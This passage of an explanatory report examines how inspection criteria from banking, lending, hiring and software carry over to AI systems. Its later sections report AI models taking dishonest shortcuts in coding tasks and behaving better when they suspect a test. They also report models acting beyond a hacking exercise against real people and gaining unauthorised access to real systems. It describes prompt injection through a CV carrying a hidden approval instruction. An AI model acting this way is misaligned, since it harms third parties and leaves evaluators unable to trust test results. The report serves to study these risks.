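where eᵢ is the share of the original applicants in score band *i* and aᵢ is the share now. Suppose 30%, 40% and 30% of applicants used to fall in the low, middle and high bands, and the shares are now 45%, 35% and 20%. The index is about 0.11. By a common rule of thumb, anything under 0.1 counts as stable and anything over 0.25 as a large shift, so this scorecard deserves a closer look. The index is a simple warning of distribution shift, and it works just as well if a neural network produces the scores.

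The assistant has no score bands, and its uses are open-ended. Under the 2011 guidance, banks should verify any extension of a model beyond its original scope. People notice when a scorecard is extended, because someone has to connect the formula to a new loan product. An employee can extend the assistant's use in a few seconds by asking it to compare two applicants. The purpose of the old criterion still holds, but the bank now needs logs of what people ask the assistant, and someone to read them.

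The vendor can also change the assistant. Under the guidance, banks should validate purchased models as they do their own and review each model at least once a year. If the bank validates the assistant in January and the vendor replaces the underlying model in March, the validation file will look current for another ten months but describe a system the bank no longer uses. (Makers of cleared medical devices also update their products after approval, but under rules about which changes need review.) The bank can rerun a fixed set of test questions after each update, but only if the vendor announces it.

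Outcomes analysis fits the scorecard best of all. If the scorecard predicts that 4% of 5,000 borrowers will default, the bank should expect about 200 defaults, and chance would rarely take the count below 173 or above 227. A count of 290 would mean that the scorecard is too optimistic. But the test covers only people who received loans, so it can't reveal whether the scorecard wrongly refuses a whole group of reliable borrowers.

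A summary of a loan file has no later event to compare it with. Reviewers can check samples against the files, but this takes time and gives limited assurance. If they read 300 summaries and find no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an assistant that writes 20,000 summaries a month would make about 200 serious errors. The sample also covers only the kinds of requests staff were making when the reviewers drew it.

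The 2011 guidance dealt with this situation reasonably well. It said that when banks lack the data for a validation tool, as they sometimes do, they should pay more attention to the model's limitations, inform senior management and consider restricting the model's use. A validator who followed this advice would record that nobody could analyse outcomes for the assistant, and managers would know about the gap. The danger is that the bank instead measures something easier, such as how satisfied staff are with the summaries. Staff may well give high ratings to a fluent summary that leaves out a missed payment.

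Effective challenge carries over to AI most easily, because it concerns the people doing the checking. A validator with enough authority can keep the assistant out of lending decisions, whatever technology it uses. Competence is harder to ensure, because the bank's experts probably know the scorecard as well as its developers do but cannot inspect the assistant vendor's training data. They can still attack the assistant from outside, for example by trying to make it reveal another customer's details.

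### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's version is SR 26-2 and the OCC's is Bulletin 2026-13. The new text also supersedes a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering, according to the Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdraws a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

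The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the text of SR 26-2, keeps effective challenge and the three elements of validation. But it now counts only "complex" quantitative methods as models. It no longer covers simple spreadsheet arithmetic or software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most for banks with over $30 billion in assets. They state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply, although they can still act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor model management.

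The law firm Orrick compared the two texts in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) and found that the new one drops detailed discussion of how to verify computer code, set early-warning measures and analyse cases in which staff overrule a model. The new text also puts less weight on keeping validators organisationally separate from developers. Orrick reports complaints that supervisors had been applying the old guidance more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. The OCC (2025) had already told its examiners that the guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year. The misreading is understandable, because the 2011 letter called for a yearly *review* of each model, including whether the existing validation was enough.

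The new text addresses AI in a footnote, which excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks such as making payments) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The footnote applies the principles to other AI models, such as a neural network that scores loan applicants. For these models, the new text is an improvement in one respect, because it states that evaluating a model's theory may be less practical than measuring which inputs drive its outputs or comparing it with other models. This keeps the purpose of the conceptual soundness check but changes the method, as Salay and colleagues recommended for car software.

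The boundary can fall within a single product. Suppose a language model reads applicants' pay slips and passes an income figure to the scorecard. The scorecard is in scope and the language model is not, yet a misread income produces a wrong score. A careful validator would still find the problem, because the guidance covers the quality of a model's inputs, but a less careful one could miss it by validating only the scorecard's formula.

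In April the agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". The consultancy Protiviti (2026) still described it as forthcoming in June, and it does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. In 2021 the agencies and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) asked how financial firms manage AI and whether clearer rules would help in an earlier request, the CFPB's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

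In the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026), dated 4 November, the OCC issued a framework for its examiners to use in evaluating how banks use AI. The title follows an executive order of autumn 2026, and the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies it previously called artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026) notes that the framework is mainly relevant to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance covers the others.

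The framework suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank gives it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-following agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This is a useful correction because the April definition of a model excludes many simple rule-following programs.

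Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the OCC considers some of the established principles on model risk "instructive". The OCC would adapt the scope and frequency of checks to systems that can give different answers to the same question, or that a vendor updates continuously. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. These points address most of the strains in the assistant example. But the framework sets no standard, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves by it.

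### An open gap or a false pass

Leaving generative AI out of the guidance is defensible. A trade blog for auditors, Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*, accepts that putting a drafting assistant through a validation process meant for quantitative methods "produces paperwork, not assurance". If so, the exclusion prevents a misleading pass. A bank without a validation report has to think about what else would show that the assistant is safe, which it might not do if it had a long one.

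The opinion article in American Banker agrees that the old framework fitted language models badly and that applying it rigidly was slowing their careful adoption, but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it. Stanley argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026) that banks still have to face the risks even if regulators find definitive guidance impractical. Pape reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) that state attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

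A gap in inspection is safer than a misleading pass only if people can see the gap. Regulatory Council uses the term "orphan" for an AI system that a bank lists as outside model risk management and that no other department has taken on. The entry "out of scope" can then look like the result of a review. American Banker similarly criticizes banks that have an AI committee, a list of approved tools and a ban on all others, but no evidence that anyone follows these rules. In such a bank, excluding AI from model risk management has replaced one source of false assurance with another.

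The gap is also smaller than it appears from the footnote. Under the same footnote, banks should use their existing risk management to guide the controls on excluded systems, and laws on lending, customer data and outside suppliers still apply. By June, examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, an association of state regulators published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

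The agencies were probably right not to demand a conceptual soundness review of a rented language model, but they had less reason to exclude the parts of the guidance that suit it. An inventory of systems, an independent challenger and a duty to tell managers what nobody could test would all work for a language model much as they do for the scorecard. Without a common standard, two banks can rent the same model and check it very differently, and an examiner has little basis for calling either one wrong. This argument rests on how the measures work, since nobody has shown that a bank suffered losses because it validated a language model under the old guidance or failed to validate one under the new.

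### The sample form for refusing credit

A bank that uses AI in lending must also meet an older and more literal requirement. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, a US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them how to obtain these. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. Regulation B's sample form lists common reasons the lender can tick, such as insufficient income, length of employment and overdue debts, and has a space for "other" reasons.

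This works well with a simple scorecard. Suppose the pass mark is 320 points and an applicant scores 280:

| | Most points available | Applicant's points | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past payments | 200 | 185 | 15 |
| Share of credit limits in use | 150 | 60 | 90 |
| Time in current job | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Total | 400 | 280 | 120 |

The main reason is that the applicant is using too much of their existing credit. Full marks on the other two items would raise the score only to 310, so a letter giving time in the job as the reason would be misleading. Anyone with the scorecard can check this, and the applicant can act on it by paying down a card.

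The form is based on the assumption that lenders refuse people for reasons on a short, familiar list. A machine-learning model may use hundreds of variables, including where people shop. The real reason for a refusal may not be on the form, and a clerk or a program may then tick whatever comes closest. Lenders could tick a box on every form whether or not their letters describe the real reasons, so an inspector who checked only for ticked boxes could not tell whether the reasons given were the real ones.

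The CFPB addressed this in two circulars, which state how it thinks enforcement agencies should apply the law. In Circular 2022-03, it took the position that a lender cannot excuse vague reasons by saying its algorithm is too complex to understand. In Circular 2023-03, it said that a lender may not tick the nearest reason on the form if that is not the actual principal reason, and may have to give a more specific reason than those listed. For example, if a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of what they bought, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender should tell the customer which purchases counted against them.

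These circulars never bound lenders as a regulation does. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 interpretive rules, policy statements and advisory opinions, according to Regulatory Council. Whether or not the two circulars were among them, a lender would be unwise to base its practice on them or to treat a withdrawal as permission. The withdrawal did not change Regulation B, which requires lenders to state specific principal reasons. In December 2026, Regulatory Council still described a reason copied from a generic list as insufficient if it does not reflect the actual basis for the refusal.

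Regulators could therefore fix the form's failure without a new law, because the rule behind it had always concerned the real reason. Identifying that reason can still be technically difficult. For a complex model, lenders often use a second program to estimate which inputs mattered most. The 2022 circular warned that such explanations are approximations and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may not be possible for every model. A language model that helped rank applicants will also readily write a plausible reason for its ranking when asked, but that reason may not have influenced the result.

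Regulatory Council proposes a test in which an auditor samples refusals where AI played a part, tries to reconstruct what drove each decision, and compares this with the reasons given in the letter. This could identify inaccurate letters, which a count of ticked boxes cannot do. The auditor needs access to the model's inputs and workings, but a bank that rents its model may not have this access under its contract.

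### New York City's bias audits

Hiring has an inherited criterion of a different kind, a calculation that lawmakers took from an older set of rules. In 1978 four US federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which covered written tests, interviews and other ways of choosing staff. The guidelines compare selection rates, the share of each group's applicants who get through:

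impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group with the highest rate.

Suppose 60 of 200 men and 20 of 100 women pass a test. The rates are 30% and 20%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.67. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treated a ratio below 0.8 (the "four-fifths rule") as evidence of adverse impact. The employer then had to justify the test, normally with a validity study. One common type follows the people hired and checks whether those with higher scores do the job better, because otherwise the test rejects women without helping the employer choose better workers.

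New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies the ratio to automated tools that score or recommend candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has calculated its impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in the city that it uses the tool.

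The calculation depends on who passed, not on how the tool chose them, so it means the same for a neural network as for a written test. But the city left out the next step, which is to make the employer show that the tool identifies better workers. Under Local Law 144, an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.67 must publish the figure but can then keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, so a rejected applicant could sue, and the published ratio might help the case.

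The validity study would have mattered because a good ratio is no evidence that a tool works. A program that picked candidates at random would have a ratio close to 1. The 1978 guidelines would not normally have caught that program either, since they required the study only where there was adverse impact. Local Law 144 doesn't require the study even in those cases, where a useless tool does the most harm.

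The city's rules also introduced a weakness of their own. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the employer interviews the 20 with the highest scores:

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median score | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
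| Among the top 20 | 16 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 0.25 |

The published ratio would be 1.00, although men are four times as likely to get an interview. For this employer, a pass at the median is almost uninformative, because the ratio could be the same whether the tool treated women fairly or very unfairly at the top of the range. A ratio calculated at the employer's real cut-off would show the difference, and it would have been the one used under the 1978 guidelines, which are based on actual selections.

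### How few employers posted an audit

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers to test whether job seekers could find the required documents. The students found audit reports for 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates for 13 (3.3%).

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may use them in ways the law does not cover. The city's rules apply only if the tool's output replaces human judgement, overrules it or counts for more than any other factor. Each employer decides for itself whether its use is covered and does not have to publish the decision. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether an employer has nothing to report or is breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

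Nearly all the audits that the students did find reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may treat groups fairly, but the same discretion could also explain the high ratios. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 40 of the tools score below 0.8. If 35 of those 40 employers drop the tool, or decide that their recruiters don't rely on it enough for the law to apply, the public sees 65 audits, of which 60 (92%) report ratios of 0.8 or higher. Some of the 35 may have dropped a biased tool, which is a good result and one the law is meant to produce, but readers of the published audits could not tell how many.

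In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two. One reason may be that people could not get through: when the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls did not reach the department. Candidates are also unlikely to complain about a tool if they never receive the notice that would tell them about it. The low number of complaints is therefore little evidence that employers were following the law.

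The department had also examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The cases are only potential because the auditors faced the same uncertainty about who the definition covers. But the gap is too wide for the definition alone to explain, which means the department's own check had been giving false assurance.

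Poor enforcement and poor fit call for different remedies. If the department had found all 17 cases and every company had complied, New Yorkers would have more audits to read, but the audits would still use the same median-based ratios and include no validity studies, so better inspectors would not have helped the women in the example above. A better calculation would do nothing at a company that never publishes one. A third problem, employers' discretion over whether the law covers them, comes from how the city drafted the law and would arise with a paper test too.

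Most of what went wrong in New York therefore has little to do with AI. Both the ratio and the missing validity study are suitable for AI hiring tools. An employer can track the performance of people chosen by a neural network as easily as that of people chosen by a written test. However, like a bank that studies only the borrowers it accepted, the employer would not learn how the rejected candidates would have done.

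## Tests of general-purpose AI models borrowed from software release

Companies release general-purpose AI models, such as the one behind the bank's assistant, much as they release other software. Engineers test a new version, and customers get it if the results are good enough. This practice assumes four things: a change that passes the automated tests is a good change, the same input gives the same result, a product behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it, and known kinds of flaw have known fixes. All four assumptions have exceptions in ordinary software too, but engineers know roughly where to expect them.

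The law seldom requires these tests, but companies use them in decisions about safety. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that the company uses the results in deployment decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks from its models.

### How SWE-bench grades a code change

On a large open-source project, automated tests run on each contributor's proposed change, called a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, then reads the change and decides whether to merge it into the main code. The tests can be incomplete because of this review. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that became a standard measure of coding ability, uses the tests without a maintainer's review.

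Each SWE-bench problem comes from a fault that somebody reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change without seeing the tests. The grader then runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone. The other passes both before and after the human fix, and checks that the model's change hasn't broken anything else. The model solves the problem only if every test passes.

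Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February, and a model writes a fix that works only for 2024. If the tests include no other leap year, the fix passes both sets of tests, although the program will crash again in 2028. A maintainer who read the code would probably notice the problem.

In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, three engineers to each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 it had stopped reporting scores on this version, for reasons it gave in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4%. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, so working code changes failed. Others checked for features that the description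 left out.

The audit covered only problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the 500 would be flawed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier been confident that the share was between 5% and 10%. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

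The other reason was that models had seen some of the answers. The problems and their fixes are public, and AI companies train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. OpenAI also had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, and all three reproduced the human fix or specific wording for some of them. A pass on such a problem may reflect memory more than skill.

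OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. It estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, a model that passed 80.3% must have passed some broken ones, equal to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Weak tests that accept incomplete fixes could explain part of this. OpenAI's human reviewers named weak tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of the tasks.

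Memorised answers and weak tests make a model look more capable than it is, while overly strict tests make it look less capable. An inflated score would mislead a company choosing a coding assistant. For a safety team checking whether a model has become dangerously capable, a score that is too low is the greater risk because it could falsely reassure them.

### What maintainers thought of code that had passed

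METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written changes. It also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so some of their rejections reflect differences of opinion. After adjusting for this, METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests.

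The study's figures also allow a rough estimate of how informative the tests are. Five models each attempted 95 problems, making 475 attempts:

| | Passed the tests | Failed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 265 | 210 |
| Changes that maintainers would merge | about 99 | about 8 |
| Share that maintainers would merge | 37% | 4% |

About 22% of the attempts were good enough to merge, including 37% of those that passed the tests and 4% of those that failed. The tests are therefore much better at identifying bad changes than at confirming good ones. About 45% of the changes that maintainers would reject had passed. That rate is roughly midway between those of the informative and uninformative checks in the opening section, which passed 10% and 90% of unsafe systems. The 8 is the least certain number in the table, because METR had maintainers review failed changes for only 27 problems and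 found a valid change for one.

Maintainers rejected some changes because they were poorly styled or ignored the project's conventions, and others because they broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported fault.

METR does not claim that models cannot pass review. The models had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the code, but METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may well do better. The general point about the tests should hold for longer than the figure of one half, because a better model does not make an incomplete test more thorough.

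### Grading by what a maintainer would accept

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, tried to build maintainers' judgement into the grading of its benchmark FrontierCode. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain and listed what they would require of a change. A change that misses any requirement marked as a "blocker" scores zero. The other requirements add to the score according to their weight.

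One FrontierCode task asks for a single function to handle every warning message in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was correct, so it would pass an ordinary test. But if somebody later changed where the function sends warnings, the message would be split in two, and the maintainer had made this a blocker. FrontierCode also runs the model's own tests against the old, faulty code. Tests that pass on that code do not detect the fault.

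Each task's author also tried to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, and wrote a valid but unusual one to see whether the grader would reject it. Few inspection rules are tested on known defects in this way.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a fault everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score in the company's comparison at 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1, while Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The gap between the two models grew from about 10 points to 28, so much of the difference between them did not show on the older, easier version.

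The 45.5% is an average score, not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. A change that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so the share that cleared them all must be at least 45.5% and is probably higher. If the changes that cleared them scored 80% on average, the share would be 57%.

FrontierCode still has weaknesses as an inspection. Maintainers wrote their requirements in advance and do not read each submission, so a change can pass with a fault that nobody listed. Language models grade some of the criteria, including readability. Cognition keeps the tasks private, which makes them harder for models to memorise but prevents outsiders from checking the company's claims about accuracy. Epoch AI labels its entry for the previous version, *FrontierCode 1.1*, "Not enough info".

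### What one clean run proves

An engineer who finds a fault in an ordinary program first tries to reproduce it by giving the program the same input. After changing the code, the engineer runs the program on that input again, and one run without the fault is good evidence that it has been fixed. The exceptions are faults that appear only occasionally, for instance because they depend on the exact timing of two processes.

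A language model writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens, usually choosing each one at random from the likely candidates. The same request can therefore produce different answers. The differences can grow when the model works as an agent, taking a series of actions such as running commands and editing files, because early choices affect later ones.

Variation between runs can decide whether a model passes a safety test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, identified an incident in a simulated hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the exercise, affecting real people and organisations, in 9 of 43 runs. If all the runs had the same settings, an evaluator would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong after one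 run and a 31% chance after five.

The blogger peralice (2026) found a similar split in a smaller experiment, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Every run gave Claude Fable 5.2 the same starting prompt and a programming task with a tempting but dishonest shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs.

Rarer faults are much harder to find. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100 runs on average, independently each time. The probability that *n* runs are all clean is 0.99ⁿ. If an inspector begins with a 50% belief that the model has the fault, clean runs should change that belief as follows:

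| Clean runs | Chance that a model with the fault gets this far | Belief that the model has the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 49.7% |
| 10 | 90% | 47.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 26.8% |
| 300 | 5% | 4.7% |

One pass is therefore almost no evidence that this fault is absent. It takes about 300 clean runs to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%, by the same calculation that gave the number of miles a driverless car would need.

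When an automated test fails for no obvious reason, programmers often run it again and accept the change if it then passes. This is reasonable if the cause is a slow network. But if they test an AI model the same way and allow five attempts, they have a 97% chance of accepting a model that fails half the time.

The remedy is to repeat each test and report how often the model fails. Lu and colleagues run each model five times and average the results, which is useful for ranking models. But five runs have only about a 5% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 100 runs. Running 500 different tasks once each gives a fair estimate of a model's average performance, but not of its reliability on any one task. The average may be the wrong measure for a dangerous action, and the hundreds of repetitions needed to test a single situation can be expensive.

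### Models that suspect a test

Ordinary programs do not behave differently when tested unless somebody designs them to. Volkswagen's engineers did this with diesel software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, probably because its training data describe many tests and test tasks often look artificial.

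Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as intended.

Anthropic's own assessment of the model in November 2026 included a narrower measure. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored the evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. The figure was 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. The 96% and 43% figures can both be right, because a model may consider that it is in a test without acting on the idea, and the two organisations ran different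 tests.

Neither figure shows how much better or worse the model behaves when it suspects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks when it has no suspicion and in 2% when it does. If it is suspicious in 96% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of about 2.3%. If it is suspicious in only 10% of its real work, the rate there will be 9.2%, about four times as high. The test would be accurate if suspicion made no difference to the model's behaviour, or if the model were just as suspicious in real work. The test's accuracy therefore depends on the effect of suspicion on behaviour and on how much more often suspicion arises in tests than in use. Anthropic's report gives little or no estimate of that effect, according to cheema.

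One can measure part of this effect by changing what the model knows. The blogger peralice added a sentence to the shortcut task saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, since the experiment took a couple of days and tried only one change to the prompt, the most informative one from the blogger's earlier work. Telling a model about a test is also different from letting it guess. Still, the result is direct evidence that knowledge of a test can improve a current model's behaviour while the test lasts.

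A model can also behave badly while suspecting that it is in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's hacking exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were part of the simulation. It also often acted against them in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

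A model can be wrong about whether it is in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

Better test results can therefore have more than one explanation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being evaluated. A test score alone could not settle this, because either cause would produce the same good result.

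### Why prompt injection has no equivalent fix

Software security depends heavily on known fixes for known kinds of flaw. One of the best-known flaws is SQL injection, named after a language for querying databases. Suppose a shop's website asks for a customer's surname, and a carelessly written program pastes whatever the customer types into a database command. Someone who types part of a command instead of a name can then change what the database does. The fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the surname separately, so the database treats the surname only as data, whatever it contains.

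This makes inspection easy, because an inspector can look up every database command in the code and check that it uses parameters. A pass is strong evidence that the code resists even injection attacks nobody has thought of yet, because the fix does not depend on recognising them.

Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection because the attacker supplies an instruction where the system expects data. For example, an employer might ask a language model to judge whether a CV meets the requirements for a job, and the applicant might hide a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous. A database handles commands and data differently, but a language model receives the employer's request and the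 CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. It has no separate channel for data, so parameterised queries, which keep data separate from commands in a database, have no equivalent in a language model.

Developers can train models to prioritize the developers' instructions, or can mark outside text as data. David C accepts that these methods make attacks less likely to succeed, but they don't eliminate the risk. He advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an outsider may always be able to trick into misusing its privileges. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

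David C bases his case on how the models work, not on a measured rate of attacks, and concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection as programmers can eliminate SQL injection. A new design could prove him wrong, but until one does, some familiar security checks give weaker evidence than they used to. Suppose a tester finds an attack, the developer responds, and the tester repeats the attack without success. With SQL injection, the tester can confirm in the code that the cause is gone, but with prompt injection, the result may show only that one wording no longer works. Because an attacker can rephrase a request in endless ways, as David C warns, a filter that blocks all 500 phrases on a test list might still let a new one through.

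### Software checks that still work

Checks transfer best when their results do not depend on how the model behaves. One example is access control, which limits what a user or program can reach. If a system that reads strangers' emails has no permission to send money, a malicious email cannot make it send any, even if the email completely misleads the model. David C recommends that while a model processes text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party would.

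After its July incident, AISI reached a similar view, that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected (AISI, 2026). The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring runs in real time, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In the four Anthropic cases, the instructions described a restriction that the network did not enforce. An engineer could probably have exposed the error with an old-fashioned check, by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment.

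Logging also remains useful, because attackers usually need several attempts and a record of failed actions can reveal them early. Patching, the installation of fixes for known flaws, is still useful because a model runs on servers, operating systems and code libraries with the same weaknesses as those used for other software. An inspector can still check for these flaws by comparing the installed versions with a public list. Installing a new version of the model, however, may correct one behaviour and alter others, as the update that caused Waymo's school-bus fault did. Tests of the hand-written code around a model, including structural coverage, remain informative about that code.

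Access control works only for actions the system never needs to take. A coding agent must be able to change code, and if the company also lets it merge its own changes, it can do damage without exceeding its permissions. For that part of the agent's work, the company has to rely on the automated tests or have a maintainer read the code.

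## Studies of how people read an approval or a pass mark

An uninformative check creates false assurance only if somebody trusts its result too much. Critics of certification tend to merge three claims: that people trust a product more when it has an approval or a mark, that they trust it more than the mark justifies, and that they then drop other precautions. Researchers have tested the first claim repeatedly, with mixed results. There is less evidence that the trust is excessive, and very little that people become less careful.

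### Trust in labelled AI

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the first studies of labels for AI. The researchers surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, matched to the census by age and gender. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison) and rated both from 0 to 100. The researchers then introduced the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss label that companies can obtain after an independent audit against 35 criteria. Participants rated the same two uses again, this time assuming the AI had the label.

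| Average rating | Without label | With label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 | +4.6 |

All four increases were statistically significant. Scharowski and colleagues report standardised effects of 0.27 to 0.51, which they call small to medium, measured relative to how much the change varied between people. Relative to the spread of the original ratings, the changes were only 0.18 to 0.30, so ratings differed far more between people than they did before and after the label. The study also had no control group. People who have just read about a label and are then asked the same question again can guess what the researchers expect, which may account for some of the increase.

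*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three later experiments that avoided this problem by showing the label to some people and not to others. A simple label increased both trust in an AI system and the intention to use it, and a label that listed the principles behind it had a stronger effect. The 128 participants in the first experiment were hardly typical of the public, since they were recruited through social media and direct messages and their average age was under 28.

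People who had seen a labelled system also trusted an unlabelled one less. An uninformative label can therefore harm makers of sound products who never applied for it, as well as mislead buyers of bad products.

In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label grading their trustworthiness. Higher grades increased people's trust in a product, their intention to use it and the price they thought it was worth. They judged unlabelled products much like those with a middle grade, although they had no information to justify this.

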